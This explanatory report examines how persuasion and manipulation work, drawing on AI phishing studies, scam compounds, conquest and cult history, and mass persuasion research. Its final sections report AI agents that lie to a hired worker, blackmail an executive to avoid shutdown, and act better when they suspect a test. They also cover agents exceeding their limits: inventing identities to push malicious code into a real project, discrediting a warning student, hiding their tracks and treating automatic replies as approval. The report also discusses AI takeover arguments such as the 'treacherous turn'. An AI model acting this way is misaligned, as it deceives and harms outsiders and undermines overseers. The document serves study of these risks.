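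The study may also understate what AI can do. The university had told its staff a week earlier to expect a phishing exercise, and the researchers used fairly small models that could run on their own computers. But the university's spam filter let every message through, which a real attacker couldn't count on. A click is also only a first step, since the target must still enter a password or make a payment.

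Cost may matter more than the difference in skill. Each AI-personalised email cost about three cents. A person spending seven minutes on each would have needed nearly ten working weeks to write all 3,310. The AI emails produced 330 clicks, compared with 24 for the human-written ones.

Nobody has published a comparable success rate for recruiting spies. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. He didn't say how many had agreed to help. Court cases leave out the people who refused and the spies who were never caught. Many of the spies who were caught had volunteered, without anyone having to persuade them. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who betrayed many of the agency's Soviet agents, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered his services.

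### Which influence techniques hold up?

Popular accounts often credit con artists and spies with mastering psychological techniques. Psychologists have tested many of these techniques, and the results vary widely.

The finding on conformity has replicated best. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after his accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2023 with 210 people, who gave wrong answers 33% of the time, close to Asch's result. Paying people for correct answers reduced the rate to 25% but didn't eliminate the effect.

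Later research also supports the finding that people obey authority, although ethics rules now prevent anyone from repeating the original experiments in full. In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. In 2006, Jerry Burger ran a safer version that stopped everyone at 150 volts. In his study, 70% of participants were willing to continue past that point, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's.

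Conformity and obedience both fall when somebody else resists. A single dissenter in Asch's group reduced conformity to between 5% and 10%. When two of Milgram's accomplices refused to go on, 10% of participants continued to the highest voltage, compared with 65% in his standard version.

Modern scams use both effects. The FBI describes investment scammers who move victims from social media to a messaging service and introduce them to groups of supposed industry insiders. The victim then sees several people agree that the investment is sound, with no outsider there to object. Criminals also pose as police officers or bank staff so that victims will trust their authority.

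Other well-known techniques look weaker. Asking for a small favour before a large one (the foot-in-the-door technique) has a small average effect, explaining 2–3% of the variation in whether people comply. Making an outrageous request first and then a modest one raised agreement from 34% to 51% in a 2021 replication by Genschow and colleagues. But Feeley and colleagues (2012) pooled earlier studies and found that people often said yes and then didn't follow through. The most famous claim for subliminal advertising, that hidden messages in a cinema increased Coca-Cola sales in 1957, was fabricated.

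The weak result for small first requests seems to conflict with romance scams, which usually start with small payments. This may be because the experiments mostly involve a brief exchange between strangers, while a scammer has weeks. Or the small payment may help by showing the scammer which victims are worth more time. In that case, the scammer's success would come partly from choosing the right people, and would be weaker evidence of the power to change anyone's mind.

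Psychologists have looked for unusually skilled manipulators, mainly among people who score highly for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical willingness to use others). Michels (2022) combined 143 studies and found that such people were no more intelligent than average. Most research on them relies on their own reports of how manipulative they are, so it can't show whether they are unusually good at it.

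### What criminals and states now do with AI

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the $893 million, business email compromise for $30 million and romance fraud for $19 million. The romance category includes "distress" scams, in which a criminal clones a relative's voice and pretends to be that relative in an emergency. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these scams.

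These figures are hard to interpret. Most people can't tell whether an AI wrote the message that fooled them, and the FBI says many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, so the true share could be much higher. The investment figure might also include some scams that merely advertised an AI trading product. The bureau's comparison tables for older victims have no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so they can't show a trend.

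Voice cloning has not caused a visible surge in British figures for CEO scams, in which a fraudster impersonates a chief executive, though it seems to suit these scams best. UK Finance recorded only 197 cases in 2025, the lowest number ever, and losses fell by 53% to £5.6 million. Better checks by banks and companies could explain the fall, and one small category of fraud in one country proves little.

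North Korea has used AI to place people inside companies. It sends out IT workers who use false identities to get remote jobs, earn money for the government and sometimes steal data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical tests and then do the work. The FBI notes that in job interviews with suspected voice fakes, the applicant's lips didn't always match the sound, or a cough could be heard but not seen. It says the aim generally seems to be access to private computer networks.

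These workers still needed help from people in the United States, because AI can help an applicant through an interview but somebody has to receive the employer's laptop. Christina Chapman, an American, kept employers' laptops running at her home in Arizona so that the workers appeared to be in the country. With her help they got jobs at 309 American companies, and the scheme earned more than $17 million. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

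*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on automated scam conversations. It draws on interviews with 145 people from inside scam operations in Southeast Asia. Most were trafficking victims whom criminal gangs had forced to build online relationships before steering the target towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. In a division of about 300 people that the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust, mostly by text and from scripts. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

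From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period said workers used ChatGPT every day. The workers used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Some gangs were also testing AI-written greetings and having one worker run several AI-assisted chats at once. But nobody described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end.

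Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could take over the trust-building by having 22 volunteers chat by text with two partners for a week. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI agent. The researchers gave it a life story and software that added typing errors, delayed its replies and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. They also told it never to admit to being an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% agreed when the AI asked, compared with 18% when the human partner did. The volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy, and one called it "a very good listener".

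This is a striking result for models from 2024 and early 2025, but the group was very small: 46% is about ten people and 18% about four. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training and none of a real scammer's experience, and chatting was part of their regular work. The AI and the humans also recommended different apps. The experiment shows that an AI can win enough trust in a week to get a small favour, but not that it would outperform a professional scammer or that the volunteers would have handed over their savings.

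The scam operations had a more practical reason for keeping people in these jobs. The insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI models by the message. That may change as AI gets cheaper and police raid more of the compounds. Even then, Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep control of the final stage, when the victim hands over the money, because the gangs consider it too important to leave to a machine.

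## What does the record of conquerors, cult leaders and demagogues show?

Fraudsters and spies usually get something from one person or company, but conquerors, cult leaders and demagogues have brought thousands or millions of people under their control. A few of these leaders started with very little. Writers on AI risk have paid most attention to the conquerors, especially the Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires in the early 1500s.

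### The argument from the conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three conquerors who had no godlike powers to argue that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. He was answering the view that an AI would need almost godlike powers, because China is far more capable than any one person and still can't take over the world.

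Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell a little over two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at their first meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

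Kokotajlo argues that three such successes, from one small region within a few decades, are too many to put down to luck or individual genius. He hadn't heard of Afonso when he began writing, but he expected a third case to exist, looked for one and found it. He also argues that technology can't fully explain the conquests. The Aztecs and Incas could kill men in armour, the Spaniards had little gunpowder, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. His "non-expert guess" is that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the Europeans had learned from earlier conquests and which included knowing how to win allies and which promises they could get away with breaking.

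Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world, even with few resources, modest advantages, little local knowledge and internal quarrels. An AI might therefore need only the advantage in cunning that Cortés had over his opponents, rather than the ability to talk anyone into anything. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up in charge. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that an AI takeover "would mostly not be military".

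The argument is that technology alone doesn't explain the conquest, so cunning must explain the rest. It fails if another factor could explain the rest, and historians of Mexico have proposed several.

### Why did people side with Cortés?

By the final assault in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, according to Kokotajlo's own figures, so about 99% of the soldiers on his side came from Mexico. The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. In Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains that the Tlaxcalans also supplied food, local knowledge and a safe place to retreat to.

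Cortés's allies had aims of their own. After the war, Tlaxcala negotiated partial self-government for the rest of the century. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* adds that its people won exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms. Cortés didn't have to create the allies' hatred of the Aztecs or their mistaken expectations of Spanish rule. Carballo explains that a dominant city in Mexico usually taxed its subjects and left their politics and religion alone, whereas Spain was starting to rule its colonies directly.

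The Spaniards later broke their treaties and imposed their rule on the whole region. Kokotajlo sees this as a precedent for a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong.

The Spaniards also won allies by force. *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) points out that the Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards before joining them. Cortés wrote that he burned more than ten of their villages, including one with over 3,000 houses, and that the Tlaxcalans made peace to save their homes and families. Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler, offered a year's tax relief to towns that stayed loyal, but this was a weak incentive for people who expected horsemen to burn their houses.

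Supplies mattered as well. In 1521 the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards, and many of Cortés's allies left. In Cortés's account, they returned just after news came from the coast of another ship, with gunpowder and crossbows. Townsend infers that they were making a practical judgement about who would win. The usual explanation is that they returned because Aztec priests had predicted a great victory within eight days and it didn't come. If Townsend is right, the alliance depended much more on Spanish strength than on anything Cortés said.

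### How much did Cortés achieve by manipulation?

Cortés deceived people. He presented himself as the ambassador of a great king, although he had launched his expedition without permission and the governor of Cuba sent an army to arrest him. Kokotajlo thinks the claim to represent a powerful state may have been crucial in getting Cortés an audience. Scammers who pose as a company's CEO borrow authority in much the same way. Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, also describes him sending an old, scarred, one-eyed musketeer through a forest, firing his gun, so that local people would take the musketeer for a being with dangerous powers.

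Cortés probably never convinced the Aztecs that he was the god Quetzalcoatl returning from the east, despite the famous story. Townsend shows that the full story first appeared in the 1560s, and that Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for a god. Kokotajlo doesn't rely on the story.

Cortés also couldn't speak directly to the people he supposedly outwitted, and depended on Malintzin, an enslaved teenager, to interpret for him. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, notes that a recent history by Stefan Rinke often shows the interpreters speaking alongside Cortés. So at least some of the diplomatic skill that writers credit to Cortés was probably hers.

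The capture of Moctezuma would be the best evidence of Cortés's cunning, but Townsend doubts his account of it. Cortés claimed that Moctezuma welcomed him to Tenochtitlan, agreed to serve the Spanish king and became his prisoner within about a week, and that he then ruled the empire through Moctezuma for more than five months. Yet about 500 Spaniards were living among some 250,000 people and depended on their hosts for every meal. Townsend thinks Cortés seized Moctezuma only in April 1520, when the army from Cuba arrived and Cortés had nothing left to lose. He had a good reason to lie about the date. The Spanish king could lawfully annex only land that its rulers gave up voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so Cortés needed to show that Moctezuma had submitted before his people rebelled.

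Moctezuma may also have had a sensible reason for letting the Spaniards in. They had been winning battles in open country, and Townsend argues that heavy losses near the capital could have set off revolts among his subjects. According to HistoryNet's summary, the historian Matthew Restall goes further and argues that Moctezuma was manipulating the Spaniards, and that Cortés was in control of "nothing and no one". If Townsend or Restall is right, Cortés's most successful deception was the story he told his king, which historians then repeated for centuries.

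This affects how much weight to give Kokotajlo's later research. He based his original essay on Wikipedia articles. To test it, he wrote down his expectations in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* before reading a 1,400-page history, then reported how accurate they were. This was a good guard against hindsight, but the book was William Prescott's account from the 1840s. According to Dyck, recent historians have been trying to escape Prescott's influence because he made resourceful Europeans the main actors and gave Indigenous people secondary roles. Kokotajlo took from Prescott the claim that Cortés ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, which Townsend doubts.

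Even so, Kokotajlo marked his prediction that the Aztecs would prove less cunning in diplomacy as "unclear". He found better evidence that the Spaniards had more information. Pizarro spoke to Cortés before setting out, while the Incas didn't know what had happened to the Aztecs. Kokotajlo also points to Japan in the 1850s, where the government learned from the Dutch that an American fleet was coming, and its leader stayed well away from the visitors. Knowing what a stranger has done elsewhere seems to be a useful defence against manipulation. Someone who lacks that knowledge may fall for an ordinary trick, so their mistake doesn't show that the trickster was unusually persuasive.

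### Smallpox, steel and the meaning of conquest

In the comments under the essay, Matthew Barnett argued that disease was the main cause of the Spanish victories. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, starting the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo replied that disease had played no part in Afonso's success, and that even an empire that had lost 90% of its people would have vastly outnumbered the invaders. Barnett answered that when most of a society's people die, its chain of command collapses too. Their disagreement was about whether an empire's power falls in proportion to its population or much faster.

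Historians also disagree about how bad the Mexican epidemic was. Tenochtitlan's population fell by 40% in 1520 alone, according to PBS's *How Smallpox Devastated the Aztecs*. McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1994) discusses Francis Brooks's argument that the epidemic was only "a mild attack of smallpox". Cortés gave the disease little weight in his letters, but Aztec chronicles call 1520 the year of the pustules, according to EBSCO's *Aztec Empire smallpox epidemic*.

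Smallpox spread after Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala and entered Tenochtitlan, so it can't explain how he got that far. The Aztecs then drove him out in mid-1520, killing between 400 and 600 Spaniards. The epidemic struck before he returned to besiege the city, and may help explain why his second attempt succeeded. But it also killed many of his allies, which is one reason Townsend doesn't consider it decisive.

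She gives most weight to technology, including ships and printed books as well as weapons. The Spaniards were nearly invincible on open ground, and in the final campaign they fought for several weeks before losing a man. A commenter under Kokotajlo's essay quoted a military historian who thought horses, steel or disciplined formations would probably have been enough on their own, and who described Portuguese warships as practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo agreed that technology was the main factor but doubted that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have matched Cortés. If the technological advantage was that large, cunning explains less of the Spaniards' success.

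Another critic, replying to Kokotajlo's predictions, denied that the Spaniards had conquered the Americas in the usual sense. The critic argued that they had destroyed two new and unpopular empires with local help, and that most people didn't come under their control until much later. Kokotajlo answered that the moment that mattered was when the local people lost their last realistic chance to drive the invaders out, even if the worst consequences came a century later. This is a fair reply, and it also applies to AI, because people could lose the ability to remove an AI long before it did them any obvious harm.

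These objections weaken Kokotajlo's explanation more than his broad claim. Cortés did take power without being stronger than everyone else combined, but he did it by joining an existing conflict and bringing weapons, horses and a supply line that one side wanted. Manipulation helped him get an audience and gain time. An AI that followed his example would need something valuable to offer people who were already looking for help against a rival. Not every well-armed adventurer succeeded. Dyck describes the disastrous expedition that Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of the Mexican war, led to the northern Inca empire in 1534.

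### A cult with a measured recruitment rate

Cult leaders don't have armies, so their success should depend more on persuasion than conquerors' success does. The Unification Church is a useful case because a researcher counted the people who turned it down. Sun Myung Moon founded the church in South Korea in 1954, and by the 1970s many people in Europe and America believed that it brainwashed young recruits.

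The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this belief in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She followed about 1,000 people who had accepted an invitation to one of the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979 and spent at least a weekend there with members who were trying to convert them. About 90% didn't join. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. The share who joined would be even lower if it included everyone who had ignored a recruiter in the street.

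Barker also found that the people who seemed most suggestible were not the most likely to join and stay. Converts were often idealistic young people who were already looking for a purpose. John Lofland and Rodney Stark, who studied an early American branch of the church in the 1960s, found that friendship with existing members mattered a great deal in conversion. So the church mostly found people who were open to its message, but it also changed the lives of those who stayed. Many gave up careers and married partners Moon had chosen for them.

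The Unification Church never had more than a few hundred full-time members in Britain. In Japan it became much larger and richer, partly because members sold religious objects at inflated prices and told followers that donations would relieve their ancestors' suffering. A Tokyo court later found that about 1,500 people had lost around 20 billion yen, or well over $100 million. The church also made political connections, and when Japan's ruling party questioned its 379 national lawmakers in 2022, nearly half reported some contact with the church. Politicians had reasons to associate with it without converting. Some shared Moon's hostility to communism, and the church could provide election volunteers.

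The church lost this protection after July 2022, when a man whose mother had given it about 100 million yen shot and killed Shinzo Abe, a former prime minister he associated with the church. The killing drew public attention to the church's political connections. The government then asked a court to dissolve the Japanese branch, and the court did so in March 2025. The church survives in other countries.

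A manipulator can do well with a very low success rate if each convert gives a great deal. An AI that wanted money might need only a few devoted followers with savings, though their relatives would have a strong reason to expose it.

### How much did oratory do for Hitler?

Adolf Hitler is the standard example of a man who gained power through his speeches, but he was already a well-known speaker in 1928, when his party won 2.6% of the vote.

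| German national election | Nazi share of the vote |
|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | 18.3% |
| July 1932 | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | 43.9% |

The main change after 1928 was economic. By early 1932 about six million Germans were registered as unemployed. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà et al., 2021) found that the Nazis gained more votes in places where spending cuts and tax rises hit harder.

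In a 2018 study, Peter Selb and Simon Munzert collected data on more than 400 of Hitler's public appearances between 1927 and 1933 and compared how the vote changed in places near and far from them. The speeches had a negligible effect in nearly every election. The exception was the 1932 presidential run-off, which Hitler lost after a very short and one-sided campaign. The method can't detect an effect that reached the whole country at once, for example through newspapers, or measure how much his speaking helped him to take over the Nazi Party and hold it together. But the study is strong evidence against the idea that his speeches converted the crowds who heard them.

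Hitler never won a majority in a free election, and his party had just lost two million votes when he became chancellor in January 1933. He got the job because a few conservative politicians, led by Franz von Papen, persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. They wanted his voters' support and thought they could control him, since Nazis would hold only three cabinet posts including his own. At that point, Hitler gained more from his influence over this small group than he could have from more rallies.

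The Nazis gained much of their remaining power through violence. After a fire at the parliament building in February, the government suspended civil liberties and arrested thousands of Communists. The Nazis still fell short of a majority in the March election. Later that month, parliament gave Hitler the power to make laws on his own, with the Communist members in prison or in hiding and Nazi paramilitaries in the building.

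Maja Adena and colleagues found in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015) that while the democratic government controlled radio broadcasts, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with good reception. Once Hitler's government took over the broadcasts, radio helped the party gain votes and members. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired in places with little of it. The effect of propaganda therefore depended on who controlled the radio and what listeners already believed. Hitler found much of his support among people whom the crisis had made desperate or angry, and he could create more once he had the power to silence his opponents.

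### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that this pattern is normal, and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. He reasons that if people had evolved to believe whatever they heard, others would have exploited them until listening did more harm than good, and communication would have broken down. Since people still listen to each other, they must have ways of filtering what they hear. Mercier thinks they compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh any arguments for it, and ask whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. When these checks give no reason to accept a claim, people mostly keep their existing opinion.

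On this view, a demagogue succeeds by voicing what the audience already thinks. Field experiments on election campaigns support Mercier's broader claim. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of them in 2018 and estimated that adverts, leaflets and visits had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. They did find some effects when campaigns contacted voters long before the election, though these faded, and when campaigns took unusual care to identify persuadable voters.

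Mercier accepts that people hold many false beliefs but argues that they seldom act on them in ways that require much sacrifice. In 2016 many Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring. One man went there with a gun to free the children, and most of the others did nothing.

Critics of this view point out that people are bad at spotting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled more than 200 studies in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 2013 the philosopher Kourken Michaelian used such evidence to argue against an earlier version of the theory, which Mercier had helped to develop. Michaelian thought that we can usually trust what people tell us because most speakers are honest, and that listeners' vigilance contributes little. Dan Sperber, another of the theory's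 originators, replied that speakers are honest because they expect listeners to check. Mercier adds that people judge honesty by asking what the speaker stands to gain, more than by studying the speaker's face or voice.

That check works only if people know whom they are dealing with. Rimasauskas got past it by using a real supplier's name, and Madoff by paying out reliably for years. Mercier's theory is therefore more reassuring about open propaganda than about impersonation or deception built up over years.

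Repetition is another difficulty for Mercier's account. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that people rated false statements as more likely to be true if they had seen them before, even when they knew the correct answer. The increase was modest, and the statements were trivia that gave people no reason to be suspicious. But Mercier's account suggests that their existing knowledge should have protected them better.

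Small average effects can also decide close elections. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated in 2007 that the arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. An effect of that size would be negligible in most elections, but George W. Bush won the decisive state of Florida by 537 votes out of nearly six million.

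History alone can't settle the argument, because it is too easy to explain every case afterwards. If a demagogue succeeds, Mercier can say that the audience already agreed, and if he fails, that the audience was vigilant. Testing these explanations requires a record of what people believed beforehand, or a comparison with similar people who never heard the message. Such evidence exists for Hitler's speeches and for modern election campaigns, and it mostly favours Mercier, but we have none for the conversations in which Papen persuaded Hindenburg.

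## Have AI systems manipulated people without being told to?

In AI-assisted fraud, a person usually makes the decision to manipulate people, as fraudsters, conquerors and demagogues in history did. But in a few documented cases, AI systems have lied to people or threatened them without being asked to. The earliest cases come from tests in which the experimenters arranged much of what happened. In July 2026, an AI agent invented identities and used them to pressure a real software developer.

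### Two early tests

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center tested what the model could do. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out, the model messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit for help. The worker asked, half jokingly, whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

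The testers had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for GPT-4, but nobody told it to lie, so the lie was one of the few parts of the episode that came from the model alone.

Two years later, Anthropic published a set of simulations called *Agentic Misalignment*, in which 16 models from several developers managed the email of a fictional company. In the best-known version, emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

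Anthropic's researchers had placed the executive's secret alongside the threat of shutdown and deliberately left the model few other ways to prevent it, so these percentages describe one contrived situation. In a variation, they told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs it judged to be real and 6.5% of those it judged to be a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

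### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured how well models could break into computer networks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of this exercise, with seven models and two versions of the network. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

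In the most serious case, Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get harmful code into a real open-source project, software that anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then opened an account under a false identity and submitted its code. When the maintainers didn't accept it, the agent opened a second account, posed as an independent developer and publicly endorsed the first account's work, according to SecurityBrief UK. It also sent messages and files directly to people to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code.

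A student in Texas, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the submission contained malware. The agent then used a fake account to discredit him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence that the incident had harmed anyone.

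Human scammers use similar methods. The second account made it look as if an independent person agreed with the first, much as investment scammers fill a chat group with fake insiders. Demir may have played the same role as the lone dissenter in Asch's experiments, who made participants less likely to go along with the group.

The institute's security staff discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because the agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. Until then, nobody had been watching the agents as they worked, and the maintainer and the student had resisted the agent without help from the people running it.

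Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that Mythos 5 held back from more extensive hacking. That restraint did not keep it from deceiving the maintainer.

### Was it an honest mistake?

In August the institute's main explanation was that the agent had deceived people to complete its task. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also deceived people in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The institute hadn't told them to avoid social engineering, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

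Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Its behaviour would be much less worrying if it had good reason to think they were. The institute's researchers tested this in October by recreating the incident in a simulation, starting from the point where the agent was about to submit its code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

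When an agent's record of its work grows too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers edited this summary, removing misleading words such as "persona" and adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

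After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said a real person would be harmed. Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack.

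Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and examined the reasons it gave for thinking he wasn't. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. In 17%, it reasoned that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world around it was artificial, although the date was correct.

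Every faulty reason supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion let the attack continue. Less capable Anthropic models made these errors less often, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They had no access to the training details, so their evidence for the cause is indirect. They also relied on the model's written reasoning, which may not show what produced its behaviour.

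In its first public response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic emphasised the need to discuss how to test capable agents safely. By October it was more critical of the model and judged the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). Anthropic had by then investigated other incidents in which its models attacked real systems during tests, and had found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards the view that its targets were simulated.

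It made no difference to the maintainer what Mythos 5 believed, though the dispute over that affects how we judge the model. An agent that poses as an independent developer to praise its own code is practicing strategic deception in Jones and Bergen's sense, whatever it believes about the reader.

### What do the test conditions excuse?

The institute had switched off the cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity, and had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. It wanted to find out the most the models could do. These choices made the incident possible, and the filters might well have stopped it. The agents hadn't broken out of a sealed environment to get online.

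But a missing filter doesn't explain why an agent would invent a colleague to vouch for it. Filters and network restrictions limit what a model can carry out, while the model itself came up with the plan to deceive the maintainer. A human security tester hired to attack a practice network also wouldn't normally need to be told not to trick strangers.

It is also unclear how unusual the conditions were. The institute noted that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it tested, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited users without the safety classifiers it puts on Fable 5, its general-release model. Those users may have their own safeguards, but Fable 5's classifiers do not necessarily protect people contacted by the invited users' agents.

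Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These counts don't show how often either model manipulates people in difficult tasks, because all the runs came from a single exercise with prompts that were sometimes faulty. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and some were not attempts to manipulate anybody.

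Earlier runs also influenced later ones. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. If one agent's behaviour makes similar behaviour more likely in the next, ten affected runs are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

### Do newer models behave better?

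To compare models safely, the institute built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts at a difficult task had already failed and the model appeared to have open internet access. Other AI models simulated the websites and maintainers. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

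Astra used a wider range of social tactics than Mythos 5 had in July. It created false identities and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It sometimes made harmless contributions before the harmful one, which can earn trust much as Madoff's reliable payments to his early investors did.

In the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks in early testing, Astra also asked its operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. The software always sent the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. Adding one sentence that declared everything not listed to be out of scope reduced full attacks in the same ten scenarios from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Clear instructions would therefore probably have made the July incident less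 likely, though they would not have ruled it out.

OpenAI reported that in its own tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The two results are compatible because the institute tested one narrow kind of violation in situations chosen to provoke it.

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues compared eight models on the same set of exercises:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver harmful code | Main reason given for not going ahead |
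|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons for stopping in the last column matter almost as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code, but mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might have gone ahead, and the rate rose with each of the three OpenAI models. Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, and they mostly stopped for the right reason.

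Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for misalignment. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

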